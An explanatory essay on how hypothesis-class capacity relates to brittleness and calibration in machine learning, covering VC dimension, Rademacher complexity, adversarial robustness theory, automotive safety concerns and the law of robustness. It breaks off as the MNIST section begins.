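# Brittle predictions and unreliable confidence in learned models, and what the size of the hypothesis class has to do with them

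## Hypothesis classes, brittleness and calibration: the basic ideas

Brittleness and unreliable confidence are two failures of machine-learned models that good average accuracy can hide. A brittle model changes its answer when the input changes slightly but keeps its meaning, as when a traffic-sign detector misses a stop sign because someone put a sticker on it. A model with unreliable confidence gives its answers probabilities that don't match how often they are right. A long-standing but disputed explanation for both failures is that the hypothesis class, the set of functions from which a learning method picks its model, is too flexible for the number of examples available. The method can then pick a function that fits the examples but behaves erratically everywhere else. Most of the terms used in this debate come from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when success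 on a sample carries over to new cases.

### Picking a function from a class

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, introduce the standard framework with a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness. Each mango is represented by a pair of numbers between 0 and 1 and labelled "good" or "not good". The shopper buys and tastes some mangoes, and wants a rule for labelling the ones still on the stall. A rule (also called a classifier, model or hypothesis here) is a function from pairs of numbers to labels. Since there are only two labels, choosing a rule amounts to choosing which region of a square to label "good".

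Infinitely many regions fit every mango tasted so far but give different predictions for the next one. The designer therefore restricts the search in advance, say to regions with a straight edge, or to the larger set of regions whose edge is a quadratic curve. This restricted set is called the hypothesis class. A neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums with simple non-linear steps between them, and its hypothesis class contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. Jung (2019) explains in *Machine Learning* that the class has to be large enough to contain a good approximation to the true relation between inputs and labels. It also has to be small enough to search, and small enough that a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be luck.

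The usual way to choose a function from the class is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the one with the lowest training error, the share of the sample that it gets wrong. The shopper cares about the true risk, the probability of being wrong about a new mango. Nobody knows the distribution that mangoes come from, so practitioners cannot compute the true risk and instead estimate it with the test error, the share wrong on labelled examples not used in training. Often several functions tie for the lowest training error, and the optimisation procedure then determines which one is chosen. For neural networks, this procedure is usually some version of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each computed from a few examples.

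All of this assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the cases met in use are independent draws from one distribution. A shopper who learns on summer mangoes and buys in winter is drawing from two different distributions. A lack of independence is harder to notice: if the test mangoes come from the same crates as the training mangoes, they are near copies of fruit that the rule has already fitted, so the test error is misleadingly low.

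A model overfits when its training error is low and its true risk is much higher. It underfits when the hypothesis class is so poor that even its best member has a high true risk. A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, noise included, so its training error is zero whatever its true risk. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if the labels are noisy enough that the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time, an interpolating model's true risk exceeds its training error by at least five percentage points, however large the sample grows. Large neural networks are often overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable parameters than training examples, and many of them interpolate but still predict new cases well.

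### Three measures of capacity

Capacity is how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary labels on a sample. For a finite class, the simplest measure is the natural logarithm of the number of members, which is about 6.9 for a class of 1,000 rules. Jung gives a far larger example, the class of all yes-or-no classifiers of 512-by-512-pixel black-and-white images. There are 2^262,144 such images, and a classifier can give each of them either label, so the logarithm is about 0.69 × 2^262,144.

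Counting hypotheses doesn't give a useful measure of size for an infinite class, such as the straight lines in a plane. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, instead measures the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, it is three. If three points form a triangle, lines can produce all eight possible labellings. This is impossible with four points. If they form a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, and every other arrangement also has a labelling that no line can produce.

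Linear rules on m features have VC dimension m + 1, which *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) notes is also their number of parameters. For other classes, the two numbers can differ. The family of sine curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can fit any labelling of suitably placed points. Much confusion about large neural networks comes from assuming that having many parameters is the same as having high capacity.

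Rademacher complexity measures capacity on a particular sample, by testing how well the class can fit pure noise. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, define it as follows. Take the n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, ignore their labels, and flip a fair coin for each to get a random sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. Find the function in the class that agrees best with the coin flips, and average the result over all possible flips:

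R = E [ max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since an infinite class may only approach its best value.) A class with one member has complexity zero, since a fixed function agrees with coin flips no better than chance. A class of functions with values ±1 that can reproduce every pattern of flips has complexity one. For linear functions whose weight vector has length at most B, on n inputs of length at most r, the complexity is at most Br/√n. If B and r are both 1, this bound is 0.1 for a hundred examples and 0.01 for ten thousand. The bound does not depend on the number of features, so limiting the size of the weights can limit capacity even in a model with millions of them. This is the rationale for weight decay, a penalty on large weights and the most familiar form of capacity control.

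Theorists use these measures to bound the gap between training error and true risk. All three are properties of the class, not of any individual function in it. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a small, low-capacity class can consist entirely of very complicated functions, and the theory's guarantees apply to it unchanged. So one cannot tell the capacity of a class by inspecting one trained model from it, however complicated its function. A training procedure may also reach only part of the class, in which case the effective capacity is smaller than the nominal one.

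### Robust error, margin and the Lipschitz constant

Measuring brittleness requires first specifying which altered versions of an input should get the same answer as the original. These versions form the input's perturbation set. Most research uses all points within some distance ε of the input. For images, that distance may be Euclidean, which combines the changes across all pixels, or the largest change to any single pixel. Perturbation sets based on small rotations, fog or stickers are equally legitimate. The choice of set is a judgement about the task, and a model that is robust under one choice can be brittle under another.

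Robust error is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation makes the model wrong. Leaving the input unchanged counts as an allowed perturbation, so robust error is never below ordinary error. If a model misclassifies 5 images in 100 unaltered, and small changes can make it misclassify another 30, its ordinary error is 5% and its robust error is 35%. Some papers use a slightly different definition. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) counts an input as robust when the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around it, whether or not that class is correct.

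The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point where the model's answer changes. Finding it exactly is hard for a neural network, but a lower limit follows from how steeply the model's output can vary. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. The constant belongs to the numerical score underneath the label. The label itself jumps at the decision boundary, so, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) observes, no classifier that uses more than one label can be Lipschitz in the strict sense.

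Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is positive and "no" when it is negative, and the score has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Moving the input by a distance d then changes the score by at most 2d. If the score on some input is 0.4, the input must move at least 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 before the score reaches zero, so no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the answer. Establishing this does not require a search for attacks.

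The guaranteed distance is only a lower limit. The constant is set by the function's steepest point anywhere in the input space, and the function may be much flatter around this input, so the true margin could be 0.5 or 5. The constant also means little without the scores. Multiplying every score by ten gives the input above a score of 4 and the function a constant of 20, but the guaranteed distance is still 0.2. Shrinking the Lipschitz constant therefore helps only if the scores shrink proportionally less.

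With more than two classes, the guaranteed radius depends on the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives a Euclidean radius equal to the gap divided by (√2 × L). The √2 is needed because one perturbation can lower the highest score and raise the second-highest at the same time. For example, a gap of 0.4 with L = 2 gives a radius of about 0.14. Much of the literature, including the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), calls this gap the margin, but here "margin" always means the distance in the input space.

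### Calibration and its error

Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and the highest serves as the model's confidence in its answer. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) calls a model calibrated if, for every value of c, a share c of its answers at confidence c is right. Of ten answers at confidence 0.7, seven should be right. If only four are, the model is over-confident at that level.

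Expected calibration error condenses this into one number. One sorts a set of test answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights equal to each bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty have confidence 0.9, and 48 of those are right, so the accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. The other forty have confidence 0.6, and 24 of those are right, so the accuracy is also 0.6 and there is no gap. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. This average can hide a large gap in one bin. For applications where that matters, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points to the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.1.

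The measured error depends on the bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can conceal opposite errors. Suppose that 28 of the forty less confident answers in the example were right instead of 24. The model would then be over-confident by 0.1 in one group and under-confident by 0.1 in the other, and the error with two bins would be 0.10. With all hundred answers in a single bin, average confidence would be 0.78 and accuracy 0.76, so the error would be only 0.02. Published figures that use different bins are therefore hard to compare. The measure also leaves out the probabilities below the top one, although it may well matter for a driving system whether the second most likely reading of an empty road is a person or an animal.

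A low calibration error doesn't imply a good model either. Pavlovic describes a collection of animal pictures in which seven in ten show a cat, and a model that outputs "cat" with confidence 0.7 for every picture. Its calibration error is zero. It is not brittle, since no perturbation changes its answer, and a class that contains only this function has zero capacity by all three measures. But the model is wrong about every picture that doesn't show a cat. It is easy to get calibration and stability by giving up accuracy, but hard to achieve all three together.

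### Two entries on one list

Unreliable confidence and brittleness are both safety problems for driving perception, the part of an automated car that turns camera and sensor data into a picture of the road. The established car-safety standard, ISO 26262, did not cover a detector that overlooks a pedestrian while every component works as designed. A newer standard, ISO/PAS 21448, did, but it requires engineers to understand a system's limitations, and there was no settled list of those for neural networks. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), a group at the car supplier Bosch, drew one up in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*. They named nine "safety concerns", underlying issues that may make a system unsafe. The fifth, SC-5, is unreliable confidence information, and the sixth, SC-6, is brittleness, under which they included sensor noise, weather,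 shifts and rotations of objects, and deliberate attacks. Among the attacks, printed patches worried them most, because an attacker can put one up beside a road without hacking into a vehicle.

Confidence matters to such a system because low confidence can trigger a fallback, such as giving more weight to another sensor, starting an emergency manoeuvre or handing over to the driver. If a car hands over whenever confidence falls below 0.8, then in the calibration example it keeps control on the sixty answers at 0.9. Its designers expect six errors among those sixty, but it makes twelve. Willers and colleagues suggested judging a detector by whether it finds every object relevant to safety or else reports low confidence when it might be wrong. By that standard, a brittle detector is tolerable if its confidence drops when its answer is wrong, but not if it is over-confident, because the rest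 of the car then gets no warning.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the successor to this list, reworked the nine concerns into fourteen and sorted them into four groups by origin. It kept the name "brittleness" but broadened unreliable confidence into "uncertainty quantification challenges", partly because a neural network's uncertainty estimates are subject to the same errors on new data as its other outputs. It places both concerns in the group for characteristics of the network itself; the other three groups cover the open world, the data and the evaluation. In one of its examples of brittleness, which involves both concerns, a detector may find an object only now and then over a few nearly identical video frames, or its confidence in the object may vary widely.

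Unlike the two lists, Condurache's *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* traces both failures to the same two factors, the complexity of the hypothesis space and the suitability of the training sample. The paper's term "unsuited complexity" leaves open whether the class is too rich or too poor.

There are four competing explanations for brittle predictions and unreliable confidence. The oldest is that the hypothesis class is too flexible for the sample, so training can pick a function that fits the examples but predicts badly between them. A rival explanation is that a robust function is more complicated than a merely accurate one, so robust models need more capacity. A third is that the sample may be too small, unrepresentative or badly labelled for any sensible class to do well on it. The last is that the size of the class matters less than which of its many well-fitting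 functions the training procedure selects.

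## The view that the hypothesis class is too flexible for its sample

People who hold this view treat brittleness and unreliable confidence as forms of overfitting. In a small class, the few functions that fit the sample tend to give similar answers elsewhere. A class that is large for its sample has enough freedom to fit chance features of the sample as well as its pattern. Many functions then fit, and the learning method has no evidence for choosing between them. An engineer can reduce this freedom by limiting the class or by collecting more examples.

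### How many examples a class requires

The mathematical case starts with a single rule chosen before anyone sees the data. Its training error, the share of n independent examples it gets wrong, should be close to its true risk, just as the share of heads in many tosses is close to a coin's true bias. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the two differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), which is about 1.3% for 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05.

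A learning method compares many rules, however, and keeps the one with the lowest training error. If each of 1,000 rules has a 1.3% chance of a misleading training error, about 13 of them may mislead at once, and the method will favour any that do better on the sample than they deserve. The union bound allows for this by adding up the chances. For a finite class H with |H| members, the probability that at least one misleads is at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

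n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

With that many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every function in the class has a training error within ε of its true risk. This property is called uniform convergence. When it holds, the function with the lowest training error has a true risk at most 2ε above that of the best function in the class, because the chosen function's training error is at most ε below its true risk and the best function's training error is at most ε above its true risk.

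If a model has 100 weights, each either 0 or 1, its class has at most 2^100 members, and the natural logarithm of that number is 69.3. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is (69.3 + 3.7) / 0.005, or about 14,600 examples. With 10,000 such weights, the bound is about 1.39 million. Halving ε quadruples both figures.

The guarantee requires fewer examples if the method finds a function with no training errors. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives the bound for that case as (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ), which comes to about 1,450 examples for 100 one-bit weights and 139,000 for 10,000. Both bounds grow with the logarithm of the size of the class, so a designer with a fixed sample can get the guarantee only by limiting the class.

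For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of the class's size. The central theorem of the field is that a class of yes-or-no rules has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, credits this theorem to Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

These bounds hold for every possible distribution of the data, so they are loose for most of the distributions that occur. When a sample is too small for the bound to give a guarantee, the model may still predict well. Many interpolating networks do, which is known as benign overfitting. The view that training matters more than the size of the class starts from this phenomenon.

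### From slack to brittleness

A small example shows how a flexible class can turn a minor error into a large one. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 0 everywhere, and someone measures it at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Four of the measurements are exact, and the one at x = 2 is too high by 0.1. A quartic polynomial has five coefficients, so exactly one quartic passes through all five points:

f(x) = 0.025 · x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)

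At x = 5 this quartic predicts 0.025 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 1.0, ten times the error in the measurement. The least-squares line fitted to the same points is flat and predicts 0.02 everywhere. The quartic is also steep at x = 5, where increasing x by 0.1 raises its prediction by about 0.2.

A polynomial of degree five has one more coefficient than there are points. Adding any multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) to the quartic leaves the fit perfect, because this product is zero at every measured point. The prediction at x = 5 can therefore be any number, and the fitting procedure alone determines which.

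Between x = 0 and x = 4, the quartic is never wrong by more than 0.1, so a test on new points from that range would miss the problem. With images, the problem may arise much closer to the data. An image has thousands of pixels, and natural images make up only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of pixel values. A small perturbation can therefore move an image in a direction along which the training images hardly vary, where the sample does little to constrain the function.

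The line predicts better here because the true function is a line. If the true function were x², with the same error of 0.1 at x = 2, the correct answer at x = 5 would be 25. The quartic would predict 26 and the line about 18. Statisticians distinguish estimation error, the gap between the chosen function and the best one in the class, from approximation error, the risk that even the best one has. Shrinking the class reduces estimation error, but it can raise approximation error by more.

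### From slack to over-confidence

The argument about confidence starts from how most classifiers are trained. In the two-class case, a model turns its score s into a probability of "yes", 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training then minimises the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a linear model's weights separate the sample, so that every "yes" example has a positive score and every "no" example a negative one. Doubling all the weights doubles every score, which changes no answers but makes every correct label more probable. The loss therefore falls, and it falls again with each further doubling. It has no minimum, and it approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit and the reported probabilities go to 0 or 1.

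With one weight w and two examples, "yes" at x = 1 and "no" at x = −1, the numbers are as follows.

| Weight | Confidence on both examples | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

A flexible enough hypothesis class can separate any sample, even one with meaningless labels. Linear rules on 100 features have a VC dimension of 101, so they can separate 100 examples in general position whatever their labels are. If the labels are coin flips, the right confidence for any new input is 0.5, but training pushes the model's confidence towards 1. The model will be right about half the time on new inputs, so its expected calibration error will approach 0.5.

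A penalty on large weights stops their growth and so keeps the confidence below 1. In the two-example case, adding 0.05w² to the average loss gives a best weight of about 1.63 and a confidence of 0.84. The strength of the penalty determines that confidence, and two examples are far too few to show whether the model is right 84% of the time. The designer still has to tune the penalty on new data to calibrate the model. Scaling the weights does not move the decision boundary, so this kind of over-confidence can grow without any change in the margins.

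### Extending the theory to perturbed inputs

Uniform convergence in its ordinary form concerns errors on unaltered inputs, so the view needs a theory of robust error as well.

*PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defines an adversarial VC dimension by replacing each rule with a "corrupted" version. The corrupted rule gives the original's answer at an input if the original answers the same way for every allowed perturbation of that input. Otherwise it gives a third output, which counts as wrong whatever the label, because an attacker can always pick a perturbation that the original rule gets wrong. The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the corrupted rules can produce every pattern of right and wrong. If this dimension is D, on the order of (D log(D/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε² examples are enough to learn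 robustly.

For linear rules on m features, with perturbations up to a fixed distance, Cullina and colleagues proved that D is m + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. D is smaller if an attacker can change some features without limit. With 10 such features out of 100, any rule that uses them is always wrong, and D falls from 101 to 91.

The adversarial VC dimension can also be larger than the ordinary one. Consider a class of rules on points with whole-number coordinates, where each rule labels one point "yes" and all others "no". No rule labels two points "yes", so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose an attacker can move an input by up to one step in each coordinate, and take two examples labelled "no", at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The rule with its "yes" at (0, 0) is wrong on both, since the attacker can move either example there. The attacker can move only the first example to (0, 1), only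 the second to (1, 0), and neither to (1, 1). The rules with their "yes" at these four points therefore produce all four patterns of right and wrong on the two examples. In d dimensions, the same construction gives an adversarial VC dimension of at least d, while the ordinary one stays at 1. This weakens the guarantee but does not prove that robust learning takes more examples, a question Cullina and colleagues left open.

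Rademacher complexity gives a finer picture, because it depends on the size of the weights. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, studied attackers who can change every feature by up to ε. They proved that for linear classifiers the adversarial version is never below the ordinary one. If the weight vector has Euclidean length at most W, the adversarial version exceeds the ordinary one by at most

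εW √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, and it is never smaller than a constant multiple of this term. With W = 1, inputs of length at most 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound on ordinary complexity is 0.01. Perturbations of up to 0.01 per feature add at most 0.001 if there are 100 features, but up to 0.01 if there are 10,000, which doubles the bound. The number of features matters because tiny changes to many features add up to a large change overall. If the designer instead limits the sum of the absolute weights to W, the extra term is only εW/√n, however many features there are.

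The right form of capacity control thus depends on the attack. Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to other ways of measuring perturbations. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) restate the result in *Bridging the Gap*. The extra term scales with the number of features raised to the power 1 − 1/p − 1/r, where the p-norm limits the perturbation and the r-norm limits the weights. If that exponent is negative, the number of features drops out. A cap on each feature's change (p = ∞) with a Euclidean limit on the weights (r = 2) gives the exponent ½, as in the formula above. If both limits are Euclidean, the exponent is zero and the extra term does not depend on the number of features.

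Neural networks showed the gap expected from the theory. Yin and colleagues cite a network trained on perturbed versions of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. It withstood attacks on about 96% of its training images but only 47% of its test images, a much wider gap than in ordinary training. In their own experiments on handwritten digits, penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values narrowed the gap for linear classifiers.

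Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, settled the question that Cullina and colleagues had left open. A proper learner always picks a function from the class, while an improper one may return a function outside it. Proper learners are good enough for ordinary learning but can fail at robust learning even when the VC dimension is 1, which complicates the case for small classes.

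A version of their construction with concrete numbers shows why. Suppose there are 300 well-separated inputs, all with the true label "yes". Each rule in the class answers "yes" everywhere except at 100 points, its flaws, each of which is a small perturbation away from a different input. The class has one rule for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two rules share a flaw. These rules can't give any two points all four labellings, so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose also that only 200 of the inputs ever occur. The rule whose flaws are all near the other 100 is perfectly robust. A learner with 100 examples can avoid rules with flaws near those, but it can't tell which of the remaining inputs will occur. About half of the flaws in whatever rule it picks will be near inputs that do, so its robust error will be about a quarter. A majority vote of any three rules is outside the class but has no flaws,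 because no two rules are wrong at the same point.

Montasser and colleagues combined constructions of this kind for every sample size into a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples. They also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class with a finite VC dimension, although their bound on the number of examples can grow exponentially with that dimension.

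Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed the exponential from the number of examples needed. The method draws random resamples of the training data, fits a robust rule from the class to each one, and takes a majority vote. If some rule in the class is perfectly robust, the vote's robust error is on the order of the VC dimension divided by the number of examples. In ordinary learning, a vote of three fits is enough, but in robust learning the number this method needs depends on the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of rules and inputs swapped. For linear rules, the dual is about the same as the VC dimension, but for some classes it is exponentially larger. Montasser also proved that in such classes any method with fewer fits can fail, however many examples it has.

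These theorems support the view in that limiting the VC dimension limits the number of examples needed for robust learning. But they also undermine it, because capacity control usually means choosing the best-fitting member of a small class, and this can fail at any sample size. The remedy is to use votes among the class's members, which form a larger class. The guarantees are also relative to the most robust function in the class, so they help little if the class is so small that all its members are brittle.

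### Simplicity as a means to reliability

The philosopher John Norton argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for specific background facts, so a simple class is a good choice only where those facts favour it. Sterkenburg disagrees, and defends the preference for small classes as a means of making the training error a trustworthy guide to the true risk. This requires a class with uniform convergence, which only classes of limited capacity have, whether or not the world is simple. If the small class contains no good function, its training error will probably be high, and the designer will know to try another.

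This advice, followed to the end, would lead to a class with only one function. It also fits poorly with deep learning, where designers start from very rich classes. Sterkenburg therefore defends a second rule, to trade fit for simplicity during learning. The designer divides a large class into a sequence of subclasses and minimises the training error plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the function's subclass. This procedure, called structural risk minimisation, is the theoretical model for penalties in general.

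The penalty is still worth using if the designer doubts that the simple subclasses are any good, because it can shrink the error term a lot and enlarge it only slightly. Sterkenburg considers 100 nested subclasses with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. With δ = 0.05, the error term without a penalty is proportional to √(100 + 3.0), where 3.0 is ln(1/δ). If the best function is in the 25th subclass, the term with the penalty is proportional to √(25 + 4.6 + 3.0), which is about 44% smaller. The 4.6 is ln 100, added because there are 100 subclasses. If the best function is only in the last subclass, the penalty makes the term about 2% larger.

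This is a good answer to Norton's charge, but it concerns average error on inputs from one unchanging distribution, so by itself it gives no reason to expect robustness or calibration. Sterkenburg also does not claim that the argument covers less well understood techniques such as early stopping, and leaves benign overfitting to later work.

### Fooled linear models and shared perturbations

Guerzhoy (2023), in the lecture slides *Generalization and Adversarial Examples*, describes what we should see if overfitting caused brittleness. Different models would fail on different inputs, since each would have fitted different chance patterns in the data. Low-capacity models, such as linear ones, would be robust. Decision boundaries would be highly non-linear around adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. According to Guerzhoy, all of these predictions are wrong.

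The evidence on the first two goes back to the discovery of the problem in neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) found that many adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks with different numbers of layers or different regularisation, and even networks trained on separate data. The fooled models included simple linear classifiers with several strengths of weight decay.

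Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to too much linearity rather than too much flexibility. A linear score is a weighted sum of the features, so an attacker who shifts every feature by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For an image of 784 pixels with an average absolute weight of 0.05, a shift of 0.1 per pixel changes the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or about 3.9. This turns a score of 2 (0.88 confidence in "yes") into a score of −1.9 (0.87 confidence in "no"). On this account, adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of scattered pockets, and different networks share them because they all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that this did not explain every shared mistake.

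The calculation weakens the capacity view less than it seems to, because the sum of absolute weights is what Yin and colleagues would limit to stop their bound from depending on the number of features. Without that limit, a linear class with many features is not small when its size is measured under attack.

In a related reply, *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin argued that a linear boundary can overfit by tilting along directions in which the data barely vary, and that this happens when regularisation is too weak. Suppose the first feature is close to 1 for "yes" inputs and −1 for "no" inputs, while the second stays between −0.01 and 0.01. A boundary that uses only the first feature gives a typical input a margin of 1, but it misclassifies an odd training example labelled "yes" with features −0.1 and 0.01. A rule with weights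 1 and 20 gets that example right, with a score of −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. It also gets typical inputs right, since the second feature can change their scores by at most 0.2. But the margin of a typical input at (1, 0.01) is now 1.2 / √(1² + 20²), or about 0.06. Fitting one more training example has reduced the margin by 94%, with hardly any effect on test error. A penalty on squared weights discourages this, because the squared weights sum to 401 for the tilted rule and 1 for the original.

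Guerzhoy's claim about the shape of the boundary is also open to dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether, in networks built from linear pieces, an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece, as the linear explanation assumes. It found that the path between them crossed many pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. Networks trained to be robust behaved more linearly. These results are roughly what the overfitting account predicts, although crossing many pieces does not prove that the boundary itself is sharply curved.

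The transfer of adversarial examples between models is harder for this view to explain. Tilting can account for it if models trained on separate samples tilt in the same direction, but accidents of one sample would not usually recur in another, so a shared tilt suggests that the weak direction carries real information about the label. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) interprets the evidence this way and concludes that networks generalise by using different features from the ones people use. A penalty on the weights might still make a model rely less on such features, but more examples of the same kind would not, because the features would still predict the label.

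## The view that robust models need more capacity, not less

People who think robust models need more capacity argue that small classes often contain accurate functions but no robust ones, so shrinking the class would make a model more brittle. One reason is that a task may have a simple accurate rule but only complicated robust ones. The other is that when a model fits noisy labels, as many large networks do, a smooth fit takes far more parameters than a steep one.

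### A task with a simple rule and a robust rule

Suppose every input has three features. The first two are each +1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when they are equal and "no" when they differ. The third feature is 0.01 when the label is "yes" and −0.01 when it is "no", so there are four possible inputs. A linear rule that uses only the third feature classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 0.01.

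No linear rule that classifies all four inputs correctly can have an average margin above 0.01. The midpoint of the two "yes" inputs is (0, 0, 0.01), and the midpoint of the two "no" inputs is (0, 0, −0.01). The distance from each midpoint to the boundary is the average margin of the two inputs on that side. The boundary has to pass between the midpoints, which are 0.02 apart, so the two distances sum to at most 0.02. A quadratic rule that multiplies the first two features together also classifies every input correctly, with a margin of 1. Quadratic rules on three features have VC dimension 10, compared with 4 for linear rules. A designer who chose the smaller class would see zero test error but get a model a hundred times more brittle.

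Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed several tasks of this kind, including some where a robust classifier has to be exponentially more complex than an accurate one. These constructions prove that robustness can require extra capacity, but whether it does for recognising photographs is an empirical question.

### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a more general argument. It concerns models that output a number and learn from labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label given the input. If every correct label is +1 or −1 and annotators flip 10% of them at random, σ² = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. No function of the input can have an expected squared error below 0.36 on new examples, so a model whose average squared error on a large training set is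 clearly lower has fitted some of the noise.

Let the class have p adjustable parameters, and let the sample have n examples with d features each. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability, every function in the class with a training error of at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant L of at least

(ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Matching n labels takes about n parameters, since each label is one equation. A model of that size has a Lipschitz constant of order √d. Bringing the constant down to order 1 takes about nd parameters, which is d times as many.

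The theorem has two conditions besides the noise. First, the inputs must satisfy a property called isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Second, a small change in the parameters must change the function only slightly, and the parameters must not be astronomically large. Without this second condition, counting parameters would be meaningless, as it is for the sine curves with one parameter and infinite VC dimension. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a single real number could index a list of practically all smooth functions.

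### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

Isoperimetry takes its name from the old problem of enclosing the largest area with a fence of given length. In many dimensions it has a surprising consequence. Take any region that contains half of the inputs and extend it by a small distance in every direction, and it now contains nearly all of them. A function that changes slowly therefore has nearly the same value at almost every input. Formally, a distribution satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L,

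P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²))

Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate satisfy this with c = 1. They have length about 1 and typically lie about 1.4 apart. If d is 784 and L is 1, the probability that f differs from its average by 1 or more is at most 2e^(−392). If L is 28, the bound is about 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

The proof starts with one function, fixed before anyone sees the data, and random labels that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. To interpolate, the function must equal +1 on about half of the examples and −1 on the rest. Its average is at least 1 away from one of these two values, so it must differ from its average by at least 1 on roughly n/2 independent examples. The probability of that is about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

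A class of N such functions has N chances. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fits is at most

N × e^(−nd/L²)

This is tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, unless L is at least about √(nd / ln N). A class with p parameters has infinitely many members, but rounding each parameter to one of K values leaves K^p functions, and the condition on parameters ensures that rounding hardly changes the function. So ln N is p × ln K, which is p up to a logarithmic factor.

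To cover labels that are only partly predictable and models that don't fit them exactly, Bubeck and Sellke write each label as its expected value plus noise, y = g(x) + z. They show that if the training error is σ² − ε or less, the model's outputs must correlate with the noise, with the average of f(x)z over the sample at least ε/4. Isoperimetry makes such a correlation very unlikely for any one smooth function, and the union bound then limits the probability that any smooth function in the class has it.

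This reasoning reverses the usual argument for small classes. The model has already fitted noise, so its class must have had many functions or steep ones. Bubeck and Sellke also state their result as a bound on Rademacher complexity. For N functions with Lipschitz constant L, the complexity is at most of order L√(ln N / (nd)), or 1/√n if that is larger. The usual bound, which ignores smoothness, is of order √(ln N / n). With L held at 1, a designer can therefore use about d times as many parameters for the same guarantee. The law is consistent with the theory behind capacity control, but it counts against measuring capacity by the number of parameters.

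### The law applied to MNIST

MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. With the images rescaled to length about 1, the formula √(nd/p) gives these values:

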